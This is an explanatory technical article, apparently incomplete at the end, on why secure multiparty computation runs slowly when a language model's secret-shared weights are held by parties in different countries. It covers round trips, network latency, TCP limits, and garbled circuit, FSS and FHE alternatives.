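# How Distance Slows Secure Computation When a Model's Weights Are Split Between Countries

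## How a model runs when its weights are split between countries

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that combines them with a user's text. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. Cryptography makes it possible to run the model without keeping the whole file in any one place. In a technique called secret sharing, software splits every weight into random-looking pieces, called shares, and sends each set of shares to a different organisation. These share holders then use secure multiparty computation (MPC) to work out the model's answer together without ever reassembling the weights.

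Most research on MPC concerns private data. Hospitals, for example, might want to train a joint diagnostic model without showing each other their patients' records. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) raises another use. A model's creator could split each weight into shares held by several parties, such as state-backed research institutes in different countries, so that nobody can run the model unless all of them agree. The obstacle is speed, because the parties must exchange messages at almost every step, and when an ocean lies between them, each exchange has to wait for a signal to cross it.

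### Splitting and multiplying

A weight of 7, for example, can be split between two share holders, one in Canada and one in Japan. All arithmetic uses the whole numbers from 0 to 99 and wraps around, so 99 + 1 = 0. The model's owner picks a random number for Canada, say 62, and gives Japan 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which wraps to 7. The Canadian holder learns nothing about the weight from its 62, because each possible weight matches exactly one Japanese share, and all of them are equally likely. With more holders, every share but one is random, and the last is chosen so that the shares add up to the weight. Real systems use a far larger range of numbers. *CRYPTEN* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used MPC framework that works on 64-bit numbers and converts fractional weights to whole numbers by multiplying them by a fixed power of two and rounding.

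The user's text also becomes numbers, which the user splits in the same way. The holders can add an input to a weight, or multiply a weight by a public number, without sending each other messages. Suppose one input is 5, with shares 88 and 17. To add it to the weight, each holder adds its own two shares. Canada gets 50 (62 + 88, wrapped) and Japan gets 62 (45 + 17), which together make 12. To multiply the weight by 3, each holder triples its share of the weight, giving 86 and 35, which together make 21.

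Multiplying the weight by the input is harder, because (62 + 45) × (88 + 17) contains products such as 62 × 17, whose factors sit in different countries. The usual solution is a Beaver triple: two random numbers *a* and *b*, together with their product *c*, which the holders receive beforehand in shares. Each holder subtracts its share of *a* from its share of the weight *w*, and its share of *b* from its share of the input *x*. The holders send each other the results, add them up, and so both learn *w − a* and *x − b*. The rest is school algebra:

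*wx = c + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b)*

Both holders now know the two bracketed differences, so each can compute its part of the right-hand side from its own shares of *a*, *b* and *c*. Only one of them, here Canada, adds the last term.

| Quantity | Canada | Japan | Total, wrapped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| weight *w* | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| input *x* | 88 | 17 | 5 |
| random *a* | 90 | 41 | 31 |
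| random *b* | 23 | 31 | 54 |
| *c = ab* | 12 | 62 | 74 |
| *w − a*, exchanged | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| *x − b*, exchanged | 65 | 86 | 51 |
| product *wx* | 26 | 9 | 35 |

The number 76 reveals nothing about the weight, because *a* was random and neither holder knew it. This protection fails if the holders use the same *a* for a second weight, because the difference between the two published numbers would then equal the difference between the two weights. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) forbids reusing masks in its own system for this reason.

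Cryptographers use the term "round" for a step like this, in which the parties send messages and must wait for them before continuing. Knott and colleagues show that the same algebra works when *w* and *x* are matrices. The messages get bigger, but a matrix multiplication with millions of products still takes only one round. Waiting time increases when steps must run in sequence because each needs the result of the one before.

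### The offline and online phases

A Beaver triple contains no information about the weight or the input, so the holders can prepare a stock of triples before any user sends a request. This preparation is the offline phase. The online phase starts when a request arrives and uses up the stored triples. Published timings often cover only the online phase. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) notes that earlier work on one family of protocols commonly assumed that enough precomputed material was already stored. If requests arrive faster than the holders can prepare for them, users wait for both phases.

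Someone also has to generate the triples. Knott and colleagues leave this to a trusted third party, the dealer, for efficiency, and mention cryptographic replacements as future work. Between governments, the dealer would be a serious weak spot. It knows *a*, and every share holder sees *w − a*, so the dealer and any one holder could together recover the weight *w*.

### From one product to a sentence

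Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of near-identical layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets every word fragment (or token) draw on information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts the work inside a layer into linear and nonlinear operations. The linear operations are mostly matrix multiplications. The nonlinear ones are softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions; activation functions, such as GELU or the simpler ReLU; and normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a steady range.

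Nonlinear operations need most of the rounds. ReLU, the easiest to follow, keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero, so the holders need the sign of a number that neither of them can see. They convert their shares into shares of single bits and add these up with a circuit that handles the carries. According to the round counts Knott and colleagues list, this conversion takes six rounds for two parties and 64-bit numbers. Converting the answer back takes one more round and multiplying by it takes another, for a total of eight, compared with one for a matrix multiplication. Softmax needs exponentials, which their framework approximates by repeated squaring, and each squaring has to wait for the previous one to finish. Li and colleagues cite an MPC baseline in which nonlinear layers took more than 85% of the total time.

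The model runs all its layers again for every token it generates, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A user who asks for a paragraph therefore waits through the same sequence of exchanges a hundred times or more.

Three other techniques aim to reduce the number of exchanges. Function secret sharing (FSS) splits a function, instead of a number, into keys that let each party evaluate it with almost no online contact. A garbled circuit is an encrypted logic circuit that one party prepares and another evaluates, in a fixed number of rounds. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers, so the parties exchange messages only at the start and the end.

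### Why put the shares under different governments

A court can order a company in its jurisdiction to hand over its data, police can seize the company's servers, and an employee can copy the disks. If the company holds just one share of each weight, each of them gets only random numbers. To obtain the model, someone has to obtain shares in every country the scheme depends on.

Projects outside AI also split secrets between countries. Open Privacy's *Shatter Secrets* sends shares of a decryption key to people across a border, so that border agents cannot force a traveller to reveal it. OpenADP's *Open Source Advanced Data Protection for Everyone* cites the British government's demand for access to Apple users' encrypted data, and spreads trust over servers in several jurisdictions so that a government would need operators in more than one country to cooperate. Neither project description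 proves that the design would withstand a determined court.

Putting servers in different countries does not provide this protection if one organisation controls them all. In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) consider a developer who rents machines from two cloud companies and administers both sets. An attacker who steals the developer's credentials gets access to all of them. The researchers regard separate organisations, with different clouds and hardware and perhaps different locations, as a good approximation of independence. By the same logic, a company that ran its own servers in Toronto and Tokyo would gain little, since an order to its headquarters could cover both.

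Most of the delay would disappear if separate organisations ran servers that were close together. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025) argue for such arrangements in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, but concede that physical proximity may weaken the trust model when the parties are from different countries and distrust each other's governments. They also warn that if both parties use the same cloud data centre, a malicious employee there could see the memory of both parties' servers.

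Giving each party some of the actual weights is a cruder way to divide a model, but it needs far fewer messages. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) use this approach in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a variant in which an internationally monitored data centre runs one small but crucial part, such as a single layer. A party could try to retrain the missing weights using the ones it holds, which it could not do with secret sharing because a share on its own is noise. Martic and colleagues tested how much training it takes to replace the missing weights, and found that the difficulty depended mainly on which part was missing and less on how many weights it contained.

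### What the share holders must not do

All of this depends on the non-collusion assumption, which is that the holders who pool their shares will be too few to rebuild the secret. The number needed depends on the scheme. With additive shares, as in the example above, the weights stay secret as long as one holder refuses to take part. In replicated sharing, a popular three-party scheme, the parties hold overlapping shares and multiplication takes less preparation, but Li and colleagues point out that any two of the three parties can rebuild the secret.

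Adding countries to an additive scheme makes a conspiracy harder but slows the computation. Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Inference*, ran a small image classifier with all parties on one laptop, so the times include no delay from distance. One image took 0.5 milliseconds without protection, 466 milliseconds with two parties and 3.3 seconds with five. Every additional holder can also stop the service by withdrawing, which appeals to a government that wants a veto but makes the service less reliable for users.

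Mathematics cannot stop the servers from colluding. *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data Spaces* (2024) calls non-collusion the main basis of MPC's security and a reason why deployment is hard, and Dauterman and colleagues observe that many academic papers take it for granted. *MORSE* (2024) gives the usual defence that the servers belong to competing cloud companies, and a company that leaked its share would give its rival evidence for a lawsuit and a chance to take its customers. This is plausible for companies but carries over poorly to states, because two intelligence services that secretly pooled their shares would face neither a privacy lawsuit nor a loss of customers. Rival governments may have stronger reasons of their own to refuse, so the choice of countries matters at least as much as the choice of protocol.

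Collusion is separate from cheating during the computation. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but studies everything it receives, while a malicious party departs from the protocol. In the worked example, suppose Japan sends 5 instead of 4 in the first exchange, then continues as normal. Both holders now use 77 instead of 76, and the product comes out as 40 instead of 35. The basic protocol gives Canada no way to detect this. Li and colleagues describe the semi-honest model as the common assumption for transformers, and protection against malicious parties adds overhead. Since a government that can compel a share holder to disclose data might also compel it to alter software, semi-honest timings are best treated as a lower bound for this use.

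### Known weights and shared weights

Papers on "private inference" often treat two settings as one. In the known-weights setting, at least one server has the weights in readable form, and the cryptography hides the client's input. In the shared-weights setting, no server has the weights in readable form, so only this setting prevents any single government from obtaining the model.

Most work on cryptographic inference assumes that the server knows the model's weights. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of hosted language models in *From Models to Services*. They characterise cryptographic inference as work that assumes a curious provider, meaning that the user's data needs protecting from the company that runs the model. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), for example, the server holds the weights in plaintext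 and the system does not try to protect them. *ROSETTA* (2026) keeps the weights confidential from the client but not from the server, which hosts them.

In *EncFormer* (2026), the server supplies the model, but client and server hold secret shares of intermediate values, so the setup can be mistaken for the Canada–Japan example. Ma and colleagues use two non-colluding servers but treat the weights as public by default. Other systems do split the weights. Knott and colleagues benchmark a secret-shared model on secret-shared data, and Seo and colleagues distribute shares of each model so that no party has the whole. FHE can in principle serve the same purpose. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) lists encrypted weights as one of two common threat models and notes that the choice between them affects latency.

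Splitting the weights increases the number of exchanges between the servers. If both servers know the weights, each can multiply by them alone, but if the weights are shared, every such matrix multiplication needs a round of communication. Nonlinear operations such as softmax and GELU work on shared values in either case, so timings from two servers with public weights are useful evidence about those operations. However, these timings leave out the waits for multiplying by shared weights, which a model split between countries cannot avoid.

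## Why distance costs time: rounds, signal speed and bandwidth

The time a split model needs for one run is roughly the sum of three parts:

*time = local computation + (sequential round trips × RTT) + (data sent ÷ bandwidth)*

RTT, the round-trip time, is how long a message takes to reach the other party and a reply takes to come back. Round trips are sequential when each must finish before the next can start. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link carries per second. Von Maltitz and Carle (2018), in *A Performance and Resource Consumption Assessment of Secure Multiparty Computation*, derive much the same sum from how secret-sharing protocols work. The parties alternate between computing and communicating, and nobody can resume computing until the last share has arrived.

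Huang and colleagues ran two-party MPC on BERT-Base, a small transformer from 2018 with 110 million weights, using one text of 128 tokens as input. On links with almost unlimited bandwidth, the online phase took 5.2 seconds at an RTT of 0.02 milliseconds (ms) and 182 seconds at 70 ms. The extra time equals about 2,500 round trips at 70 ms. The difference in timings between their higher- and lower-bandwidth links suggests that the two parties sent about 3.5 gigabytes of data.

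| Link | Computing (s) | Waiting (s) | Sending (s) | Reported total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 ms, 1 GB per second | 5 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 8.2 |
| 70 ms, 1 GB per second | 5 | 177 | 3.5 | 186 |
| 70 ms, 70 MB per second | 5 | 177 | 50 | 232 |

Huang and colleagues ran both parties on one machine and calculated the network delays from the rounds and message sizes they had counted, so these totals were almost bound to fit the formula. Von Maltitz and Carle offer a better test, because they sent real messages between separate computers and used software to delay them. Running time rose linearly with the delay.

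For a single request under secret sharing, most of the time goes to waiting on almost any long link. Garbled circuits require little waiting but a lot of data transfer, because the party that prepares the circuit sends 32 bytes for every AND gate, according to Liu and colleagues. With FHE, nearly all the time goes to computing. If the holders process 128 texts together, the total wait stays at 177 seconds, but they send about 128 times as much data, which takes well over an hour and a half at 70 MB per second.

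The parts can also overlap. One party can send a garbled circuit piece by piece while the other evaluates it, so the total time is closer to the longer of the two steps than to their sum. With secret sharing, holders can work on one request while they wait for messages about another. Von Maltitz and Carle ran 1,000 small computations with an added delay of 500 ms. Running them one after another took 2,315 seconds, and running 200 at a time took 435. Overlapping requests this way produces more answers per hour, but no single user gets an answer sooner. In the BERT example, doing all the computation during the waiting would save five of the 186 seconds.

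### How long a round trip takes

Light travels about 200,000 km per second in glass fibre. Seoul and Stockholm are about 7,400 km apart, so a signal takes at least 37 ms each way, and a round trip takes at least 74 ms. Seo and colleagues ran a split model between cloud servers in the two cities and measured a round-trip time of about 250 ms.

Microsoft's *Azure network latency* lists median RTTs between the company's data centres for the 30 days ending 29 June 2025. The table below compares some of them with the minimum RTT for the shortest path over the Earth's surface.

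| Data centres | Shortest distance (km) | Minimum RTT (ms) | Measured RTT (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia – Frankfurt | 6,700 | 67 | 93–94 |
| Toronto – Tokyo | 10,400 | 104 | 159 |
| London – Tokyo | 9,600 | 96 | 230 |
| Seoul – central Sweden | 7,400 | 74 | 261–263 |
| São Paulo – Tokyo | 18,500 | 185 | 271 |

Toronto is much farther from Tokyo than Seoul is from Sweden, yet the RTT between Toronto and Tokyo is about 100 ms shorter. Most of the difference probably comes from the route. In an RTT of 250 ms, light can travel 25,000 km of fibre in each direction, more than three times the direct distance between Seoul and Stockholm. The direct line runs mostly over Russia, but Microsoft's other figures suggest that the traffic goes south. Seoul to Singapore takes 65 ms and Singapore to Sweden takes 199 ms, which add up to almost exactly the figure for Seoul to Sweden. A route through the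 north-western United States would take over 300 ms. Switching equipment also adds some delay, but much less than a detour of this size.

Von Maltitz and Carle point out that with more than two holders, the slowest pair determines everyone's speed, because each holder needs messages from all the others. If a Brazilian holder joined the Canadian and Japanese holders from the earlier example, each round trip would take 271 ms instead of 159 ms.

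New technology could reduce this delay. Hollow-core fibre guides light through air instead of glass, so the signal travels at nearly 300,000 km per second. Using it for the whole of a 250 ms route would cut the RTT by at most a third, to about 167 ms. Low-orbit satellites linked by laser offer the same speed and a straighter path. At an altitude of 550 km, the minimum RTT between Seoul and Stockholm would be about 61 ms, before any delay in the satellites or ground stations. At that RTT, the 2,500 round trips in the BERT example would still take about two and a half minutes.

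RTTs also change over time. In the June 2024 edition of Microsoft's *Azure network latency*, a round trip between Seoul and Johannesburg took 239 ms, about the same as one between Seoul and Sweden (240–242 ms). A year later, the Johannesburg round trip took 352 ms. Microsoft does not explain the change.

Damaged cables are one possible cause of such jumps. On 6 September 2025, four cable systems between Europe and Asia failed in the Red Sea. According to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, early analysis by the cable industry's protection committee pointed to a ship dragging its anchor. Microsoft warned its cloud customers of longer delays, but Doug Madory of Kentik (2025), another monitoring company, said the other large clouds had slowed too, because they all use the same cables. Gulf News' *Red Sea cable chaos* cites Cloudflare for delays of up to 30% between India and Europe.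 If that means the RTT rose by up to 30%, a link between London and western India could have gone from 137 ms to about 178 ms.

Smaller increases in delay also matter when a computation needs thousands of round trips. Aben and Vaquero Ortiz (2025), in *Baltic Sea Cable Cuts*, found that delays rose by about 20 to 30 ms after an underwater landslide damaged four cables off Côte d'Ivoire in March 2024. That would add roughly a minute to the BERT example. A hostile government could also cut a cable to slow down a shared model. Gambrell (2025), in *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East*, reported concern that Yemen's Houthi rebels were targeting Red Sea cables, though the rebels denied it. Madory says there are very few confirmed cases of sabotage.

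### Where the rounds in a transformer layer come from

Like matrix products, activation functions take the same number of rounds whatever their size. *SecMoE* (2026), on a system for models that use only some of their parts for each token, notes that processing more numbers at once increases the data sent but not the number of rounds.

**Matrix products.** A typical layer has six matrix products in sequence, and each takes one round. The holders compute the queries, keys and values (three transformed copies of the input) together in the first round. They then multiply queries by keys to get attention scores, multiply the processed scores by the values, and apply an output matrix. The feed-forward part adds two more products.

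A fixed factor, such as 2¹⁶, turns fractions into whole numbers. It appears twice in every product, so the holders have to divide by it once, a step called **truncation**. Two holders can do this without exchanging messages if each divides its own share, but the result has a small chance of being wildly wrong. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (Diaa, Fenaux and colleagues, 2024) gives the probability as the size of the stored number divided by the number of values the arithmetic can represent. For a stored value of 2³² and 64-bit arithmetic, that is about one in four billion.

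**Comparison.** To tell whether a secret number is negative, the holders need the top bit of the sum of their shares. That bit depends on carries from all the bits below it. Passing a carry up one place at a time would take about 64 rounds for 64-bit numbers, because each step multiplies secret bits.

The holders can save most of these rounds by working on blocks of bits. For each block they compute, in secret, whether it produces a carry by itself and whether it would pass on a carry from below. They then merge neighbouring blocks in pairs. A merged block produces a carry if its upper half does, or if its lower half does and the upper half passes it on. All pairs merge in the same round, so the block length doubles each round and grows from 1 bit to 64 in six rounds. Comparing *k*-bit numbers therefore takes about log₂ *k* rounds.

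Using shorter numbers therefore saves more data than time. In *VeilTune* (2026), a system for fine-tuning language models under MPC, each party sends 432 bytes to compare two 64-bit values, or 88 bytes if it first cuts them to 16 bits. That is about 80% less data, but the number of merging rounds only falls from six to four. Trying to avoid the logarithm altogether can leak private data. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) describes an earlier protocol that had this flaw, which computed the running products of a list in a single round, and replaces it with one that takes a logarithmic number of rounds.

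**Maximum.** Softmax usually begins by finding the largest attention score, to keep the later exponentials from overflowing. The holders compare the scores in pairs, keep the larger of each pair, and repeat until one is left. This takes about log₂ *n* stages for *n* scores, or seven for 128, and each stage needs all the rounds of a full comparison. The holders could compare every score with every other at once, but 128 scores would then need 8,128 comparisons instead of 127.

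**Exponential.** Repeated squaring approximates *eˣ* as (1 + *x*/64)⁶⁴, which the holders can compute with six squarings. *CryptoGen* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, instead splits *x* so that *eˣ* = *eᵖ* ÷ 2ᶻ, where *p* is small and *z* is a whole number. It computes *eᵖ* with a short polynomial, then uses the secret bits of *z* to control a series of halvings.

**Division.** Softmax also divides each exponential by the sum of them all. Knott and colleagues compute 1/*x* by starting from a guess *y* and repeatedly replacing it with *y*(2 − *xy*). For *x* = 4 and a first guess of 0.2, the results are 0.24, 0.2496 and 0.24999936. Each step takes two multiplications in sequence, and computing their default starting guess takes another exponential. *VeilTune* scales *x* first, then needs only three steps.

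**Inverse square root.** Normalisation divides by the square root of the variance, which the holders can find by a similar series of improving guesses. *Private, Efficient, and Accurate* (2022) compared a polynomial with Knott and colleagues' framework, which required computing a square root and then a reciprocal. The polynomial needed a constant number of rounds and was faster on both short and long links.

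*VeilTune* computes the GELU activation function with one comparison and six rounds of multiplication. *CryptoGen* uses degree-four polynomials and saves a round by rewriting each one as a quadratic inside another quadratic.

The table below adds up the rounds for one layer with 128 tokens. It shows where the rounds come from, but it does not describe any existing program because it combines methods from several systems. Here a comparison takes eight rounds and selecting the larger number takes one more, which matches the nine rounds that Diaa and colleagues observed for a ReLU.

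| Step | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Six matrix products | 6 |
| Maximum: seven stages of nine rounds | 63 |
| Exponential: six squarings | 6 |
| Division: three steps of two rounds, then a multiplication | 7 |
| GELU: one comparison and six multiplications | 14 |
| Two normalisations, at nine rounds each | 18 |
| **Total** | **114** |

The total leaves out the work of finding good starting guesses, so a real system built this way would need more. At one round trip per round, the holders in Toronto and Tokyo would wait 18 seconds for this single layer.

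### Why published round counts differ

Other researchers arrive at very different totals. An appendix to *EncFormer* gives 7 rounds per layer for EncFormer, 18 for an earlier system, BOLT, and 30 for another, BLB. All three combine homomorphic encryption with MPC, and the list has no entry for matrix products. It also counts each stage of finding the maximum as one round, although a comparison normally takes several. It gives BOLT's softmax six rounds, which covers the stages needed for 64 scores but not the exponentials or the division. The figure for BLB includes both and assumes 128 scores.

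Published round counts differ even for the same framework. Seo and colleagues list the rounds for a ReLU in Knott and colleagues' framework as proportional to the number of bits, while Diaa and colleagues give the logarithm of that number. The logarithm is right for the block method and matches the eight rounds derived from Knott and colleagues' own list. Each step's share of the total also varies. The maximum takes more than half of the rounds in the table above, but Huang and colleagues attribute less than 20% of the MPC overhead for a single input to it.

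Researchers also disagree on how long a round lasts. When the Canadian and Japanese holders multiply two numbers, both send their messages at the same time, so each waits for only one crossing, or half an RTT. Liu and colleagues count a full RTT for every round, which is correct if one party must read the other's message before answering.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audited 62 systems and found that researchers report rounds only selectively. Only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems was directly comparable after accounting for the model, the security assumptions and the costs included.

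Using running times avoids this problem. If someone has timed the same program on two links, its *effective round trips* are the difference in running time, excluding data transfer, divided by the difference in RTT. Suppose a program takes 5 seconds on a link with an RTT of 1 ms, including 1 second for sending data, and 64 seconds on a link with an RTT of 101 ms, including 10 seconds for sending data. Without the transfers, the times are 4 and 54 seconds. The extra 50 seconds divided by the extra 0.1 seconds of RTT gives 500 effective round trips, regardless of how many rounds the designers counted.

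The same method gave the figure of 2,500 for BERT-Base, or about 210 per layer. In von Maltitz and Carle's tests, three parties added up private numbers. By the researchers' count, this meant waiting for three messages in a row, but the measured slope was 4.6 effective round trips. The researchers attribute the difference to messages that filled two packets, because the sender held back the second until the recipient had confirmed the first.

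Effective round trips therefore include delays that a protocol's designer would not count, which makes them more useful for predicting real waiting times. However, their accuracy depends on the estimate of transfer time. If the connection was slower than its nominal bandwidth, some of the time spent sending data will be counted as extra round trips.

### Why a long link carries less data

Long connections are often slower than their nominal bandwidth because of TCP, the protocol that most internet programs use to deliver data reliably. The recipient confirms what has arrived, and the sender limits how much unconfirmed data can be in transit at once. This limit is called the window. The link is fully used only if the window is at least the bandwidth multiplied by the RTT, a quantity called the bandwidth-delay product. For a link of 1 gigabit per second with an RTT of 250 ms, this is 31 megabytes.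 With a window of 4 megabytes, the sender transmits 4 megabytes per RTT, or 128 megabits per second, and leaves about seven-eighths of the link's capacity unused.

Seo and colleagues measured 4.9 gigabits per second between two data centre zones in Stockholm, where the RTT was 1.16 ms, and about 120 megabits per second between Stockholm and Seoul. A window of just under 4 megabytes would produce the lower speed, but a slow link or lost packets could too. On such a connection, the waiting in the BERT example would take about 630 seconds, and sending its 3.5 gigabytes would take another 230.

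New connections are slower still because TCP at first sends only a small amount of data, typically about 15 kilobytes, before waiting for an acknowledgement. This limit roughly doubles with every round trip, so the first megabyte can take about seven round trips even if the designer of the secure computation protocol counts it as one message.

Lost packets do more damage on long links. The sender needs at least one more round trip to replace a lost packet, and all the holders wait for it. Traditional versions of TCP also treat the loss as a sign of congestion, halve the window and then enlarge it by about one packet per RTT. Their speed is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (RTT × √*loss rate*). If one packet in 10,000 is lost, such a connection carries about 6 megabits per second at an RTT of 250 ms, compared with over a gigabit at 1.16 ms. Newer versions recover faster. When von Maltitz and Carle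 deliberately dropped packets, running times rose by a factor of up to about 110, and the computations began to fail at a loss rate of 10%.

Engineers can recover some of the lost speed. Kumar, Culler and Popa (2021), in *MAGE*, ran garbled circuits between a Microsoft data centre in Washington state and Google servers in Oregon and Iowa. They raised the maximum window to 32 megabytes and split the traffic over several connections. With two connections to Oregon, the program ran almost as fast as with both parties in Microsoft's cloud. Iowa was harder because each connection carried less data and the computation had to wait for the slowest one.

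At 250 ms, a 32-megabyte window would allow about one gigabit per second per connection. More bandwidth costs money, though. Liu and colleagues point out that cloud companies charge high fees for data leaving their networks and reserved capacity on long-distance links is expensive.

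## Protocols that need fewer exchanges

A faster connection shortens the time spent sending data but not the round-trip time, which depends on the route. The only other way to reduce the waiting is to exchange messages less often. Garbled circuits, FSS and FHE can all do this while keeping the weights secret, but they require a lot of data, storage or computation. Less demanding methods change the model or let somebody see more of it.

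### Garbled circuits

Suppose Canada prepares a garbled circuit and Japan evaluates it. They first write the computation as a circuit of AND and XOR gates on single bits. For every wire, Canada picks two random 16-byte labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For every AND gate, it encrypts the correct output label under each pair of input labels. Japan has one label for each input wire, so it can decrypt only one output label per gate. It cannot tell whether that label means 0 or 1, but it can use the label to evaluate the next gate, and continues this way to the end of the circuit.

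Canada sends the labels for its own shares directly. Japan gets the labels for its shares through oblivious transfer, which lets it receive one of two labels without seeing the other or revealing to Canada which one it took. This takes about one round trip. Japan then evaluates the circuit alone, however deep it is. The circuit first adds the two shares of each weight, so neither holder sees the weights. Returning the result takes another round trip, which brings the network delay between Toronto and Tokyo to about a third of a second per token.

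The drawback is that this approach sends more data. XOR gates need no data if Canada chooses the labels in a particular way, but each AND gate takes the 32 bytes mentioned earlier. Long multiplication in binary needs one AND gate for every pair of digits and one for every carry. For 32-bit numbers whose product wraps around at 32 bits, there are 528 pairs and 465 carries, so each multiplication takes 993 AND gates. For 64-bit numbers the total is 4,033, which matches the 64-bit multiplier in Bristol Fashion, a public collection of circuits. A model with 7 billion weights uses almost every weight once per token, so it needs about 7 billion multiplications per token.

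| Numbers multiplied | AND gates per product | Data per token | Sending time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, full 16-bit product | 120 | 27 TB | 6 hours |
| 16-bit, full 32-bit product | 496 | 111 TB | 25 hours |
| 32-bit, wrapped at 32 bits | 993 | 222 TB | 2 days |
| 64-bit, wrapped at 64 bits | 4,033 | 903 TB | 8 days |

Adding up the products would raise these totals by a few per cent or more. A newer way of garbling needs about 25 bytes per gate, which would lower the totals by about a fifth. Canada could send the circuits before a request arrives, because they do not depend on the input, but Japan can use each circuit only once, since a second set of labels would let it open entries it should not see. An answer of 100 tokens in 32-bit arithmetic would need 22 petabytes of stored circuits.

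Garbled circuits are more practical when used only for the nonlinear operations. A ReLU on a shared 64-bit number takes about 190 AND gates, or 6 kilobytes: 63 gates to add the shares, 63 to set the number to zero if it is negative, and 63 to split the result into new shares. LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 11,008 activations each, so if they were all ReLUs, the circuits would take about 2 gigabytes per token. But the holders would then do the matrix products on shares, and would again have to exchange messages in every layer.

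### Function secret sharing

FSS shortens comparisons, which took eight rounds each in the earlier count. In the arithmetic that wraps around at 100, the numbers from 50 to 99 stand for negative values, so 99 means −1. The holders want to know whether a secret number *x* is below 50. Beforehand, a dealer picks a random mask, say 31, and gives each holder a share of it. Each holder adds that share to their share of *x*, and they reveal the sum in their only exchange. If *x* is 35, both see 66.

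The dealer knew the mask in advance, so it could translate the question about *x* into questions about the masked number. "Is *x* below 50?" becomes "Is the masked number below 81?", because 50 + 31 = 81. This fails when *x* plus the mask wraps around, so the dealer adds a second question, "Is the masked number below 31?" If exactly one answer is yes, *x* is below 50. For *x* = 35, the masked number is 66, which is below 81 but not 31. For *x* = 72, which stands for −28, the masked number is 3, which is below both. If the mask is 50 or more, the first threshold also wraps around, and the dealer supplies one more shared bit to correct for it.

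Anyone who knew the numbers 81 and 31 could work out the mask, so the dealer splits each question into two keys, neither of which reveals the threshold on its own. Each holder applies its key to 66 and gets a random-looking bit. The two bits differ if the answer is yes and match if it is no.

Ma and colleagues extend this to whole functions. They divide the input range of a function such as GELU into intervals and assign a simple polynomial to each. The holders use one set of keys to compare the input with the interval boundaries and another to get shares of the coefficients for the right interval, without learning which interval it is. They then need only a few rounds of multiplication to evaluate the polynomial.

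Other steps must still run in sequence. The holders still have to find the largest attention score in stages, although each stage is shorter. Ma and colleagues' projected times for two networks imply about 1,100 rounds for BERT-Base, or just over 90 per layer. Huang and colleagues' test of secret sharing on the same model and text length took 2,500 effective round trips, so FSS removes perhaps half the waiting.

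The keys are large because each one stores roughly 16 bytes for every bit of the number it compares, or about a kilobyte for a 64-bit number. Every number in every layer needs its own keys, and the holders have to discard them after use because hiding a second number with the same mask is as unsafe here as it is with Beaver triples. Ma and colleagues report 69 GB of prepared material for running LLaMA-7B on 16 tokens and 134 GB for 64 tokens. Delivering 134 GB over a link of 1 gigabit per second takes 18 minutes.

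These figures rise by about 1.4 GB per token, which leaves about 47 GB that does not depend on the length of the text. Most of that is probably material for the weight matrices. The holders don't have to prepare it again for each token. *PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that the weights stay the same between runs, so the parties can exchange the masked weights once and keep them. Reusing a mask for the same weight reveals nothing new.

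Ma and colleagues designed their method to work with public or secret-shared weights, but when the weights are secret-shared, each matrix product adds its usual round. The dealer is a bigger problem for governments, for the same reason as with Beaver triples. FSS also works much better with two holders than with three or more, because the known constructions for larger groups need far larger keys.

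### Fully homomorphic encryption

With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the user sends an encrypted text, the server computes on it without exchanging further messages, and the user decrypts the answer. Many FHE systems for language models use CKKS, a scheme that does approximate arithmetic on fractions and packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext.

However, CKKS limits how many multiplications the server can do in sequence. *EncFormer* explains that CKKS does arithmetic modulo a product of many primes, and each multiplication in a sequence uses up one of them. When the primes run out, the server must perform bootstrapping, a slow procedure that allows more multiplications. CKKS also has no direct way to compare two numbers, so designers replace softmax and activation functions with polynomials, which use up more primes.

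EncFormer avoids bootstrapping by using FHE for matrix products and MPC for nonlinear operations. To switch from FHE to MPC, the server adds a random mask to an encrypted result and the client decrypts the masked number, which leaves each of them with a share. The client and server must again exchange messages at every nonlinear step, but on BERT-Base EncFormer was still 1.9 to 3.5 times as fast as two systems that used only FHE.

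In EncFormer and the Llama 3 8B system mentioned earlier, the server can read the weights. To hide them, their owner would have to encrypt them too, and the server would then have to multiply two ciphertexts whenever it multiplied a weight by an input. EncFormer already multiplies ciphertexts together in its attention step, where both factors depend on the user's text. This takes more work than multiplying a ciphertext by a readable number, because the result has an extra component that the server must remove with a special key.

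Encrypted weights also take far more space. A CKKS ciphertext consists of two lists of large numbers, each twice as long as the list it encrypts. If those numbers have 1,000 bits, one weight takes 500 bytes, and 7 billion weights take 3.5 TB instead of the usual 14 GB. Weights that need only a few multiplications could use shorter numbers, perhaps 100 bits long, which would reduce the total to 350 GB.

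Whoever has the decryption key could read all the weights, so the countries would have to share the key. In CKKS, a ciphertext is a pair (*c*₀, *c*₁), and decrypting it with the key *s* means computing *c*₀ + *c*₁*s*. If Canada holds *s*₁ and Japan holds *s*₂, with *s* = *s*₁ + *s*₂, then

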